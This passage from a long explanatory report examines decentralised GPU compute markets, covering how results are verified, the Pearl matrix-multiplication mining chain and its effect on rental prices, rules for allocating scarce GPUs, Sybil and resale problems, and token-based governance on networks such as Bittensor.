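5. If one provider used the wrong operation or the wrong inputs, the referee can establish this from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee carries out the operation and sees who is right.

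The providers repeat 421 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%. Saving 100 checkpoints instead of 20 would reduce this to about 1%, but for a model with eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it would increase the storage needed from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model.

Verde finds the right result as long as at least one provider is honest. If every provider sends the same false result, no dispute arises, and if they send different false results, the referee accepts one of them. Providers who rent from the same data centre may also suffer the same fault.

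Verde still requires at least two full runs of any job it protects. A marketplace could reduce the extra computation by combining Verde with random audits, so that only about 2% of jobs are run a second time and the referee settles any disagreement between the results. A smart contract would be an obvious choice of referee, since it could also take the loser's deposit. But Ethereum's programs have no built-in support for the kind of arithmetic AI models use, and Arun and colleagues left that problem for later work. Until somebody solves it, the contract has to rely on an outside referee's report, which is another form of the oracle problem.

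### Why honest GPUs disagree

The referee compares hashes, so two honest providers must get results that match to the last digit. Different GPUs often get slightly different results because they may add the same numbers in a different order, and computers round to a limited number of digits after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

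A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel threads and then combines their results. Two GPU models with different numbers of processing blocks may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Even a single GPU can give slightly different results if the data is arranged differently in its memory. Later training steps build on these differences, and even one changed digit gives a different hash. An audit that compares hashes would then fail an honest provider only because it used a different GPU.

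In 2024 Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed a way around this in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. Each GPU calculates with extra digits and then rounds to the usual number of digits, which removes most of the differences. Some results still fall so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU gets 2.4999 and rounds down while another gets 2.5001 and rounds up. The provider records how it rounded these cases, and the auditor follows the record. According to Arun and colleagues, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the record came to 18 megabytes per training step for the language model GPT-2. Over 10,000 steps, that would be 180 gigabytes. The method also relies on the extra digits removing all the other differences, which nobody can guarantee.

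Gensyn's own solution, RepOps, makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. Each entry in the product of two matrices is the sum of many small products. RepOps lets the GPU calculate different entries in parallel but adds up each entry's products one after another. This gives identical results on different GPUs but leaves some of their processing power idle.

Arun and colleagues write in their introduction that the extra time for large matrix multiplications is less than 30%, but they measured about 35% on an older Nvidia T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090, a gaming card. Whole jobs usually slow down more. The last column of the table below compares two reproducible runs, the fewest that can be checked against each other, with one ordinary run.

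| Job | GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Cost of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Adapting a Llama model with 8 billion parameters | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5 times |
| Training DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2 times |
| Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5 times |

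These figures probably understate the overhead in practice. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with ordinary arithmetic in a 32-bit format, but developers commonly use shorter formats that save time and memory. The 2025 version of RepOps also ensured identical results only for jobs on a single GPU. Large models need many GPUs, which must also combine their results in a fixed order, so a renter could not have used that version to check a large training run.

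Audits of a model's answers may be able to allow for small differences instead. Lin and Zhang mention methods that compare the model's internal values or the statistical pattern of its answers. They also sent requests to BeeNet, a small network that already holds earnings for a week and audits by repeating jobs. In 16 requests with randomness switched off, each of two models gave word-for-word identical answers. But every request ran on machines labelled as the same type of GPU, so the test can't show how often answers would differ between types of GPU.

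### Proofs without a second run

A cryptographic proof would make it unnecessary to run the calculation a second time. The provider translates the calculation into a very long list of equations and produces a short proof that its result satisfies all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly, without a referee or an honest competitor. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company could also show that it used the promised model without revealing the model's parameters.

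Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof costs at least 10,000 times as much as the calculation itself, so a job that costs $2 to run would cost at least $20,000 to prove. They cite work from 2024 on a model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Proving one pass through the model took more than a minute, and proving one training step took about 15 minutes. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days to prove.

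Those figures are about two years old, so they aren't a reliable guide to the current cost. Lin and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that cryptographic proofs were advancing quickly, although they still based their market on repeated jobs. In *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) wrote that proofs of AI answers were still expensive for large matrices. Even if the cost has fallen a hundredfold, proving a $2 job would cost $200, while auditing 2% of such jobs costs four cents per job. For now, proofs make sense mainly for small calculations where a lot of money or secrecy is at stake.

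### Pearl and the random matrices

In a marketplace, a customer wants the result of the computing. Some blockchain designers have tried to reward useful computing without such a customer. Bitcoin's miners compete to add blocks by calculating enormous numbers of hashes that have no other use. In a "proof of useful work", the calculations would also have some value outside the blockchain. Vitalik Buterin considered this "probably not feasible", according to *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025), which presents a method based on matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models.

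According to *Pearl (PRL)* (Philpot, 2026), Pearl, a blockchain that uses this method, opened to miners on 27 April 2026. A miner chooses two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and commits to them with a hash. The hash determines noise that the miner must add to the matrices, so that nobody can make the work easier by choosing matrices full of zeros. The miner then multiplies the matrices and hashes pieces of the calculation. If a hash falls below a target, the miner earns new coins.

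An AI company could use matrices from a model it is already running, so that the same work produces a customer's answer and a chance of earning coins. In May, the cloud company Together AI (2026) announced a partnership with Pearl to do this, saying that GPUs could produce the coins "at no additional cost". It offered access to one model at a discount of more than 25%, which it planned to cover with the future value of the coins.

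Pearl's network checks that the multiplication is correct and that the numbers are in the permitted range, but by design it doesn't check where the numbers came from. Pearl's own sample program fills the matrices with random numbers, and Basu's study examines how many miners do the same.

Basu examined 8,012 workers (machines registered with a mining pool) on AlphaPool, which has about 21% of Pearl's computing power. All had GPUs that could run AI models, but the most widely used mining program contained 4,803 references to mining and matrix multiplication and no recognisable reference to AI software. It used 2.7–3.7 GB of GPU memory, less than the 16–40 GB Basu would expect for a language model at this scale. Basu also wrote a miner that used only random matrices, and the pool accepted all 44 of its submissions.

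A simple statistical test could distinguish Basu's random numbers from those in a real model, which cluster more closely around zero. However, a miner can pass the test with almost no effort by drawing random numbers from a bell curve instead.

Running a real model would also reduce a miner's income. Basu estimates it would slow mining by 10–30%. At a coin price of $0.76, an RTX 3090 earned about $0.198 an hour and cost $0.20 to rent, so the miner would lose another two to six cents an hour unless somebody paid for the model's answers. The coin price is uncertain. The study's first version used $0.21, according to the abstract in abhinaba_ai's *We spent $50 to measure Pearl's "AI mining"* (2026), and Philpot's figures for early June imply about $1. The price affects estimates of profit, but not the evidence about what the program does.

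Basu estimates that the network is equivalent to 320,000 RTX 3090 cards, draws 112 megawatts and produces no useful AI output. Basu calculates the number of cards by dividing the network's total speed by 75 trillion hashes per second, the low end of the 75 to 120 trillion range in Basu's own classification of such cards. At the high end, the number would be only 200,000. The power figure assumes 350 watts per card, although many miners use newer models.

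The sample also doesn't support a conclusion as strong as "no useful output". The speed ranges that Basu reports suggest that the 8,012 workers provide only about 5% of the network's computing power. OpenJarvis' *Pearl Mining* describes software that mines through a working language model, mainly on H100 and H200 GPUs. Basu argues that Together AI's model runs separately from the mining network and that coin revenue only subsidises it, whereas Together AI and Pearl describe the coins as a by-product of the model's own calculations. There is good evidence that the most popular mining program does no AI work, but a small part of the network may well do some.

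Philpot, who works for the mining company Luxor, reaches a similar overall judgement, although he believes the miners are running AI models to produce answers nobody has requested. Pearl doesn't seem to have published a reply to Basu, even after Uko (2026) reported the findings on 14 June in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*.

### What the mining did to rents

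Basu also measured the effect on vast.ai, a marketplace where many researchers rent cheap GPUs. The share of budget GPUs on offer that customers were renting rose from 57% to 94%. The average price of these GPUs rose by 38%, while prices for H100s and H200s rose by about 15%. Basu attributes the 15% to growing demand for AI in general and the remaining 23 percentage points to mining.

This method, known as difference in differences, assumes that prices in both groups would have risen equally without Pearl. Basu points to six months of stable prices beforehand, which supports the assumption but can't show what would have happened in May. The method also assumes that mining did not affect H100 and H200 prices, which is doubtful because Pearl's official mining pool accepts only those two models. If miners raised those prices too, the true effect on budget GPUs was larger than 23 points.

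Other problems mean the number could be too low or too high. The five GPU models in Basu's price table rose by 49% on average, not 38%, which would leave 34 percentage points of the rise for mining to explain. Basu also dates Pearl's launch to about March and links it to an early rise in utilisation, from 57% to 77%. If Philpot's date of 27 April is right, mining on the public network can't explain any increase before then.

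Elsewhere Basu reports that prices rose by 90% in two weeks. The arithmetic is correct for the RTX 3090, whose median price went from $0.145 to $0.276 an hour after the popular mining program was released on 15 May. But this is only one GPU model, in the two weeks when its price rose most sharply. Prices for the RTX 3080, 4080 and 4090 rose by 46–48% after the same date. Basu's price table gives the RTX 3090 a rise of only 31%, from $0.15 to $0.20, probably because it covers a different period, though Basu doesn't explain the difference. The 90% shouldn't be applied to budget GPUs in general, as it is in one passage of the study.

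Basu puts the cost to renters at $600,000 a year, assuming that customers rent about 2,000 machines around the clock and that the 23% increase lasts all year. Most of that sum is money that renters pay to GPU owners, though Basu calls it a deadweight loss. The waste is the electricity and machine time used on random matrices. Prices jumped so sharply after 15 May that mining very probably raised the rent of small GPUs, but nobody can say with confidence by how much.

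In a video that Basu cites, a miner moved five RTX 5090s to Pearl from a service that rented them out for AI work, and told viewers that the GPUs were doing useful work for AI. In this case, a reward for useful computing drew GPUs away from AI work.

### Correct, useful and permitted work

Pearl's network can prove that its miners multiplied their matrices correctly. The mining lottery can't show whether anyone wants the results, because random matrices are as likely to win as matrices from a real model. Basu suggests several kinds of outside evidence. Attestation could show which program produced the matrices, and a developer's signature could show that they belong to a known model. But a miner could still run a known model on questions that nobody asked.

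A paying customer is better evidence that somebody needs the work, and Pearl plans to let customers submit jobs through contracts on its blockchain. However, miners could then pose as their own customers. Suppose the network adds a bonus of $1 to every job that somebody pays $5 for, and keeps 50 cents of the payment. A miner who pays $5 from a second address gets $4.50 back plus the bonus, and makes 50 cents, before the cost of computing, on a job that nobody needs. To prevent this, the network would have to keep the bonus below its share of the payment, or find out who the customers are.

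Work can also be correct and useful but break the rules. If a doctoral student lets a start-up use her free GPU hours, repeating the run would confirm every step of the start-up's training, but the hours would still have gone to the wrong recipient. A failed experiment by an approved researcher, however, is within the rules even if nobody uses the result.

Governments would face the same question if they agreed to pause the training of new AI models while allowing people to use existing ones. Inspectors would have to find out what kind of work each data centre was doing. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author claims no expertise, the tools for this aren't ready. A pause agreed today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down. With better tools, inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared jobs to confirm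 that the data centre ran them. They would also have to account for the remaining hours, when the same GPUs could be training an undeclared model.

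## Rules for dividing scarce machines among claimants

A marketplace that can verify its GPUs and jobs still needs an allocation rule to decide who gets which machine when there are too few for everyone. Price rules suit a smart contract because the bids and payments are already on the ledger. Rules based on need or merit require somebody to judge the claimants, who can defeat these rules by using false names or reselling their access.

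### Posted prices, reverse auctions and priority fees

The simplest price rule is a posted price. A provider asks $2 an hour, and the first renter to pay gets the GPU. Renters can start at once, but the provider has to guess the right price. If it is too low, the GPUs go to whoever clicks fastest, and if it is too high, some sit idle.

Akash, a blockchain compute marketplace, uses a reverse auction, in which the sellers compete. A renter describes the machine it needs and the most it will pay, providers bid, and the renter picks a bid. The renter doesn't have to take the cheapest one, and a machine at $1.80 from a reliable provider may be worth more than one at $1.50 from an unknown provider. The auction doesn't compare one renter's need with another's, so if two renters want the last H100, the first to close a deal gets it.

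fakepixels, a newsletter writer, would let renters compete for their place in the queue, as users of Ethereum do when they add a fee to have an entry processed sooner. An independent film-maker with a festival deadline could then overtake a large studio's routine work, at least if the studio isn't in a hurry too. But an Ethereum entry takes a moment to process and a training run can take weeks, so the marketplace would have to interrupt running jobs or make urgent ones wait. fakepixels therefore suggests keeping reserved capacity for predictable work alongside the priority queue.

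### Eight linked GPUs

All these rules work badly when a renter needs several GPUs together. Suppose a server contains eight linked GPUs. A lab's model fits only on the whole server, so the lab values all eight at $24 an hour and any smaller number at nothing. Eight small users each value one GPU at $2 an hour, or $16 in total.

If the provider sells the GPUs individually at $2 an hour and a small user buys one before the lab has finished ordering, the lab pays $14 an hour for seven GPUs it can't use. Only the small user's GPU produces any value, $2 an hour. Economists call this the exposure problem. A lab that expects this may not buy any GPUs. The small users then take all eight, and the server produces $16 of value an hour instead of $24.

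A combinatorial auction avoids this by accepting bids for packages. The lab bids $24 for all eight GPUs and nothing for fewer. The auctioneer looks for the compatible set of bids with the highest total, and the lab wins. Under one well-known payment rule, each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of it, so the lab pays $16. It has no reason to bid less than $24, since its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

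*The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan for such an auction by two companies, Kelly Littlepage's OneChronos and Paul Milgrom's Auctionomics. Milgrom won a Nobel Prize for his work on auctions. A bidder might prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s for slightly less money, or be willing to let someone else's urgent job interrupt its own job. AI agents would translate these preferences from plain English into formal bids. As of September 2025, the companies had not said when the market would open.

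Finding the best set of bids is difficult because 64 different GPUs can form about 18 billion billion packages, and no known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. On a blockchain, every node would have to repeat the search. A more practical design would run the search on an ordinary computer and send the result to a smart contract, which can easily check that no GPU has two buyers and add up the bids. The contract cannot easily check whether a better combination exists, but it could accept competing solutions and use the best one.

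### Gensyn's market in time slices

Gensyn, the company behind Verde, wants to avoid this search by selling time instead of packages. If a job can stop on one machine and continue on another with exactly the same result, the renter doesn't need one particular machine for three weeks. Gensyn's *From Bundles to Time* proposes grouping machines into tiers by minimum capability, such as memory size, and selling short slices of time in each tier.

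Zang and Andrade (2025), in *Two-Sided Market Design for Goods with Perishable Utility*, work out the theory. Each tier is a separate market. A provider reports its cost, meaning the lowest hourly price it would accept, and the number of hours for which its machine is free. A renter has a budget, a deadline and a minimum useful running time. In each period, which could be an hour, the market goes through four steps:

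1. It counts the waiting jobs and the "floor supply", the providers willing to work at a fixed minimum price.
2. It posts a price that rises with the load, which is the number of jobs divided by the floor supply.
3. Renters decide how many hours to buy at that price, and the market assigns their jobs to providers.
4. Unfinished and unassigned jobs move to the next period, and each provider has one hour less to offer.

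Zang and Andrade separate pricing from matching because a price that reflected which job best fits which machine would take too long to calculate. The posted price depends only on the load, which is measured in jobs rather than hours because the number of hours people want depends on the price. As a result, a one-hour job raises the price as much as a 500-hour job.

Suppose the minimum price is $2 and 100 providers will work for it. At $2 there are 200 jobs, and each extra dollar reduces that number by 50. The market sets the price at $2 times the load, which is the number of jobs per provider. At $3, 150 jobs remain, so the load is 1.5 and the rule gives exactly $3. No other price fits the rule, because raising the price reduces the load, which lowers the price the rule gives. Zang and Andrade prove that exactly one such price exists if the rule is continuous and rises with the load, and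 renters' budgets are limited. The proof also assumes that demand changes smoothly with the price, which is reasonable for thousands of renters. In a market with five, a single departure can make demand jump past the level at which the price would fit the rule.

A unique price doesn't guarantee enough machines. If each extra dollar attracts 50 more providers, there are 150 machines for the 150 jobs at $3. If it attracts only 20 more, 30 jobs have no machine. The price then has to rise more steeply with load. Adding $5 instead of $2 for each unit of load above 1 gives a price of about $3.43, where about 129 providers match about 129 jobs. Zang and Andrade give the steepness required, but it depends on how strongly providers and renters react to prices, which the operator would have to estimate.

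Matching jobs to providers has a different difficulty, because the rule that serves the most jobs rewards providers for lying about how long they are free. The rule gives each job to the provider with the shortest window that is long enough. In Zang and Andrade's example, the posted price is $5 an hour. Provider A is free for two hours and has costs of $3 an hour, while provider B is free for four hours and has costs of $1 an hour. A two-hour job goes to A, which keeps B free for a longer one. But if B claims to be free for only two hours, it has a chance of getting the job and earning $8 above its costs, or $4 an hour.

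The proposed market instead chooses the cheapest provider with enough time. It pays that provider the second-lowest cost among the suitable available providers, or the posted price if that is lower. B gets the job, receives $3 an hour and earns $4 in total. The cost B reports affects whether it wins the job but not how much it receives, so B can't gain by misstating it. The renter still pays $5 an hour, and the platform can keep the other $2, or 40% of the rent.

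Under this rule, a provider that understates its free hours only loses jobs. To deter overstatement, Zang and Andrade assume that the market imposes a fine larger than any job's payment on a provider that accepts a job it cannot finish. They also assume that the market always detects such providers. This is more reasonable than assuming that it always detects false results, because a machine that disappears halfway through a job is easy to notice.

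Encouraging honest reporting can reduce the number of jobs served. If a one-hour job arrives before a four-hour job, the market gives the first to B, the cheaper provider, and then has nobody for the second. The other rule would have served both. Zang and Andrade prove that within one period their market always serves at least half as many jobs as the best possible assignment, whatever order the jobs arrive in. It serves as many as the best assignment if the cheaper providers also have less time, which Zang and Andrade consider plausible for individuals with spare GPUs. Data centres may have lower costs and also be available for longer, so the guarantee of one half matters more for them.

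The result for several periods covers only two providers who keep renewing their offers. If one offers three hours at a time and the other four, the honest rule causes at most one additional failed match every 12 hours. Nobody has yet extended the proof to larger markets.

The guarantee applies to the number of jobs regardless of their value, so a job worth $10,000 counts the same as one worth $5. Each job also gets only one provider, so the lab that needs eight linked GPUs could take part only if whole servers formed their own tier. Someone would then have to decide in advance how many servers to sell whole and how many to split, whereas in a combinatorial auction the bids would determine this.

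Other assumptions in the model also look doubtful. One is that a provider's idle GPU is worth nothing elsewhere, yet in May 2026 many owners could choose between renting out their GPUs and mining Pearl. Moving jobs between different GPUs also requires identical results, which Gensyn's RepOps achieves only by slowing the jobs down considerably.

The proof of honest reporting also treats every machine as an independent provider. Suppose one owner has two machines that each cost $1 an hour, and the next provider's cost is $3 an hour. If the owner offers both machines, it receives $1 an hour for the first job, because its own second machine sets the payment. If it withholds the second machine, it receives $3 an hour. A data centre with hundreds of machines would have many chances to do this. Gensyn leaves collusion, false identities and tests on records of real jobs to future work.

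### A team that cannot pay

Suppose a university team could use the same eight GPUs to study a rare disease but has no money. Its highest bid is zero, so it gets no machines under any rule described so far. Economists call an allocation efficient when the machines go to those willing to pay the most. But willingness to pay depends on how much money the bidder has as well as how useful the work is, so the lab's $24 doesn't show that its work is more important than the team's.

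fakepixels argues for an open market with a story from the investor Anjney Midha. A start-up had signed a contract for GPUs, but the supplier told it at the last minute to wait another three months because a bigger customer had offered three times as much. Yet the highest bidder got the GPUs in this case, just as it would under a system of priority fees. A more open market might have helped the start-up to find another supplier, but not to outbid its rival. fakepixels concedes that rich companies may dominate and suggests reserving capacity for students and non-profits, or giving them grants.

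A funder can award grants within an auction by giving recipients credits to bid with. If the university team gets credits worth $25 an hour, it outbids the lab and pays $24 an hour, the value the lab loses. Six weeks would cost the funder about $24,000. The auction needs no special rule for universities, and the funder can see how much value other users lose because of its choice. But somebody still has to decide which team should get the credits.

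### How public programmes choose

Many academic researchers depend on such decisions. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026), the typical academic working on AI had roughly four GPUs available at once, and 85% had no budget for renting cloud machines.

The US government's main programme for sharing scarce AI machines is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024. Government centres and private companies contribute the machines. Researchers can apply at any time with a proposal of less than three pages, and other experts review them about once a month, according to 2026 slides from the NAIRR Pilot. Awards last twelve months, and start-ups and small businesses can apply if they have a federal grant, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) introduced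 smaller requests for first experiments, with a short project description, a cap on the hours and an answer within two weeks.

By about March 2025, the NAIRR Pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, and 80% of its partners' resources were in use. So at most 58% of the requests had led to a project, though some were probably still under review. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation (NSF) counted more than 800 research projects since the launch. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) gives a figure of about 900, but that covers research teams and educators.

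These numbers are small for a country the size of the United States. NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service, and is paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, that budget, $7 million a year, would rent about 290 H100s around the clock. It also covers training, user support and the national portal, so it isn't only the cost of choosing among applicants. Even so, a public programme needs a good deal of staff and money besides its GPUs.

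Peer reviewers can judge things that a price doesn't reflect, such as whether an experiment is sound and whether it needs a GPU at all. But review takes experts' time and favours people who know how to write a proposal. An older NSF programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, approving small requests quickly and putting large ones through competitive review. Even so, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* reports that researchers at the country's leading research universities made up about 71% of users of national resources from 2014 to 2023 and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. These universities also do much of the research, so the figures don't prove that reviewers were biased, but they do show that opening a programme to everyone wasn't enough to spread its use widely.

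Canada saves reviewers' time by setting a minimum size for awards. Researchers with smaller needs can use any idle GPU without applying, but they are not guaranteed one and have lower priority than award holders. According to the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), many groups get at least as much computing this way as the minimum award would provide, so careful review may be unnecessary for much of the demand. The European Union's supercomputing body, EuroHPC, decides small requests from AI companies quickly and sends large ones to experts. India's government programme, IndiaAI, pays only part of approved users' rent, so they still have a reason to economise.

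Reserving hours for particular users can make a cluster busier. The National Research Platform, a network of university machines with more than 1,400 GPUs, introduced reservations for its A100s. Average GPU utilisation across the whole cluster then rose from 21.49% to 31.37%, according to *The National Research Platform* (2025). Demand for powerful GPUs was growing at the same time, so reservations may not explain the whole increase. The network also fills idle time with low-priority jobs, which it can interrupt when a higher-priority user needs the machine.

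Under a credit system, each group receives a budget of hours and decides when to use it. The operator can influence that decision by changing how many hours it deducts for a job. NERSC, an American government centre, once halved the hours it deducted for jobs on A100 machines until the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Government Offers Nvidia A100 Nodes at 'Half Price'*. The discount was meant to spread demand more evenly over the year. A group with no money can respond to such a discount as easily as a rich one, provided both have hours in their budgets.

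When reviewers can't distinguish between many good proposals, a programme can draw lots. On a blockchain, whoever supplies the random number may choose one that suits them. One way to prevent this is for each entrant to commit to a secret number and reveal it later. The contract adds up the numbers, divides the sum by the number of entrants and uses the remainder to pick the winner. Nobody can adapt their number to the others', but the last person to reveal can work out the result first and stay silent if they have lost. The contract therefore has to keep the deposit of anyone who fails to reveal.

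### What a contract can do without a judge

A smart contract can run part of each of these rules, but most rules for helping particular groups need facts or judgements from outside.

| Rule | What a contract can do alone | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Posted price, simple auction or priority fee | Compare offers and take payment | Evidence that the provider delivered |
| Combinatorial auction | Check a proposed result and collect payments | A computer to search for the best set of bids |
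| Lottery | Draw a winner | A list of real and separate entrants |
| Equal quota | Divide the hours | The same list, with changes as people join and leave |
| Reserved share | Hold hours back and release unclaimed ones | Proof that a claimant belongs to the favoured group |
| Credits | Deduct hours and adjust the charge to demand | A decision on each group's budget |
| Peer review | Collect scores and rank the proposals | Experts to read the proposals |

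The rules in the lower half also need evidence of delivery. For peer review, a contract could require each reviewer to commit to a score before seeing the others', and then publish the ranking. Outsiders could check that the programme funded the highest-scoring proposals, but not whether the scores were fair.

### Claimants with false names

Lotteries and equal quotas are particularly vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one claimant enters under many names. Suppose a programme divides 64 GPUs equally among 16 laboratories, so that each gets four. If one laboratory enters under 17 names, there are 32 entries, and the cheating laboratory receives 34 GPUs while the 15 honest ones receive two each. In a lottery for all 64 GPUs, the cheating laboratory would win more than half the time.

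A refundable deposit does little to deter a laboratory from claiming under two addresses unless somebody can prove that both belong to it. Four H100s for six weeks are worth about $11,000 at October's price. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a laboratory would have to deposit about $1.9 million to lose that much interest in six weeks. A far smaller non-refundable entry fee would deter cheats, but it would also bring back the price that a free programme was meant to remove.

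The usual remedy for repeat entries is to check identities. A university could issue each researcher one digital credential, and the contract could require it for entry. With a zero-knowledge proof, the researcher could show that she holds a valid credential without giving her name. The credential would produce the same tag each time she used it in one lottery, so the contract could reject a second entry. However, independent researchers would have no university to vouch for them, and a dishonest university could issue credentials to people who don't exist. Even a perfect identity check wouldn't stop a professor from asking ten real students to apply for the same project.

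Limiting institutions instead of people makes cheating harder, because it is much easier to create an address than a university. NSF is doing this in a programme for regional AI centres, with about $100 million for roughly ten awards. According to Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, each state or group of states can receive one award, each institution can submit one proposal, and nobody can help lead more than one. But a university with fifty eligible groups then has to choose among them itself, perhaps by a procedure that outsiders can't inspect.

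Price rules are less vulnerable to false names, since a claimant has to pay for whatever each name wins, but a combinatorial auction can still be manipulated this way. In the earlier example, a lab bids $24 for eight GPUs and small users bid $2 for one each. A newcomer that values all eight at $20 can't win profitably under one name, because it would have to pay the $24 that the lab loses. Instead it enters under eight names and bids $3.50 for one GPU under each, for a total of $28, which beats the lab's bid. If any one of the eight names had stayed out, a small user would have taken its GPU for $2, so the newcomer pays only $2 per name. It gets GPUs worth $20 to it for $16, and the lab, which values them more, gets nothing. Charging winners their full bids would prevent this, but it would give honest bidders a reason to bid less than the GPUs are worth to them.

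### Resale

Salmon presents resale as an advantage of the planned auction market, because every buyer could become a seller and buyers would take less risk. In a public programme that awards computing by need, resale is a disadvantage. Suppose reviewers award a university team 64 H100s for six weeks. The hours are worth about $177,000 at October's price. If the team can sell them freely and needs the money more than the computing, it will sell them to the highest bidder, and the award becomes a cash grant. This may still help the team, but the programme will attract applicants who only want the money.

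A contract can make a team's credits spendable only from its own address, but the team can still sell its password or run a customer's job under its own name. To catch this, the programme would have to examine the team's jobs. That could expose confidential data or unpublished ideas, and staff would often struggle to tell a company's model from a researcher's.

The programme could also use future hours as collateral, which suits a team with no money for a deposit. It could release a twelve-month award in monthly portions and cancel the rest if it finds a sale. A team that sells its hours in the first month risks losing eleven more portions. If all the portions are worth the same, even a one-in-ten chance of detection makes the expected loss slightly larger than the gain. In the last month there is nothing left to cancel, so the programme would also have to exclude cheats from future awards,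 which works only if they can't return under another name.

The programme could also take back unused hours automatically and give them to the next team in the queue. Teams would then have fewer spare hours to sell, but they may run pointless jobs to avoid losing their hours, and those jobs look like real use on a ledger. A gentler option is to let approved teams exchange hours. A team with a deadline in March could borrow hours from one whose deadline is in June. The contract could record the debt and reject any exchange with an outsider, but it could not prevent the richer team from also paying the other one in cash.

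## Who controls the rules, and what makes owners obey

A contract that reserves GPU hours for universities protects them only until somebody replaces the contract. Most blockchain projects keep a way to upgrade their programs, because programs have bugs and circumstances change. Whoever controls the upgrades can also cancel the reservation. A hardware owner may not need an upgrade to break the rule, since the contract can't stop the owner from using the machines for somebody else's work.

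### Votes by token, by GPU and by person

Blockchain projects commonly give each token one vote. This needs no identity checks, because a holder who spreads 1,000 tokens over ten addresses still has 1,000 votes. But anyone with enough money can buy control, including people who neither own nor use a GPU. On Compound, a blockchain lending service, eight addresses control about half of the votes, according to Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms*.

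A network can instead give owners votes in proportion to their measured computing power. An owner who splits one data centre among many names doesn't gain votes this way either, as long as the tests detect GPUs that appear twice. The largest owners of hardware have control, and researchers who only use the machines have no vote.

Quadratic voting limits large holders by charging *v*² tokens for *v* votes, so each additional vote costs more than the last. A holder with 100 tokens in one account gets 10 votes, but can get 100 votes by splitting the tokens evenly among 100 accounts. The method therefore works only if somebody verifies that each account belongs to a different person.

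Imagine a network with a million tokens and 10,000 GPUs. An investment fund holds 600,000 tokens and no GPUs. A data-centre company has 100,000 tokens and 6,000 GPUs, and 300 small owners share the rest equally. The voting rule decides which of them is in charge:

| Voting rule | Fund | Data-centre company | 300 small owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| One vote per GPU | 0% | 60% | 40% |
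| Quadratic, with verified identities | 7% | 3% | 90% |
| Quadratic, with the fund's tokens in 600 accounts | 66% | 1% | 33% |

With false accounts, the fund has more power under quadratic voting than under the simple token vote. Checking identities prevents this but gives the checker considerable influence over the result. The fund could also lend its tokens to 600 real people and pay them to vote as it wishes.

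Under all these rules, a university without tokens or GPUs has no vote on whether to reserve hours for universities. An expert council could consider its interests. AGILedger's *Compute Layer* lists an "AGI Council" among the plans for AGILedger, a proposed blockchain on which smart contracts would assign GPUs. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a panel of experts to revise the limits on training runs regularly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A council can weigh a medical study against a chatbot, which a token vote can't do reliably, but whoever appoints the members has strong indirect influence on its decisions.

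A public authority is easier to hold to account, at least in a democracy, where voters can remove the government and courts can overturn its decisions. It can also act quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that the EU's AI law lets the European Commission update its computing thresholds without the full approval of Parliament. But a start-up in Kenya that depends on a decision in Washington or Brussels has no vote there.

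### Stake and upgrade keys on Bittensor

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work with its own token, TAO. It is divided into "subnets", each a marketplace for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing files. In each subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The network combines the scores, giving more weight to validators with more stake (tokens that they or their supporters have locked up). A group with more than half of a subnet's stake can therefore largely decide which miners get paid.

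*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examined nearly two years of records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake. Stake also predicted income much better than quality did. Among validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was about 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Among miners, the correlation between quality scores and rewards was only 0.10 to 0.30.

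These figures may exaggerate the concentration of power. They include miners, who don't score anyone's work. Among validators alone, the richest 1% still held a median of 66%. If the sample also counts wallets that had left the network, the top 1% is a larger group than it would have been on any single day. But one person can own several wallets, which would make the real concentration higher. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, so the problem may partly fade as a network grows.

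Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the amount held by the 88th-percentile wallet. A majority would then require more wallets. However, a rich holder could split tokens across several wallets, as under quadratic voting.

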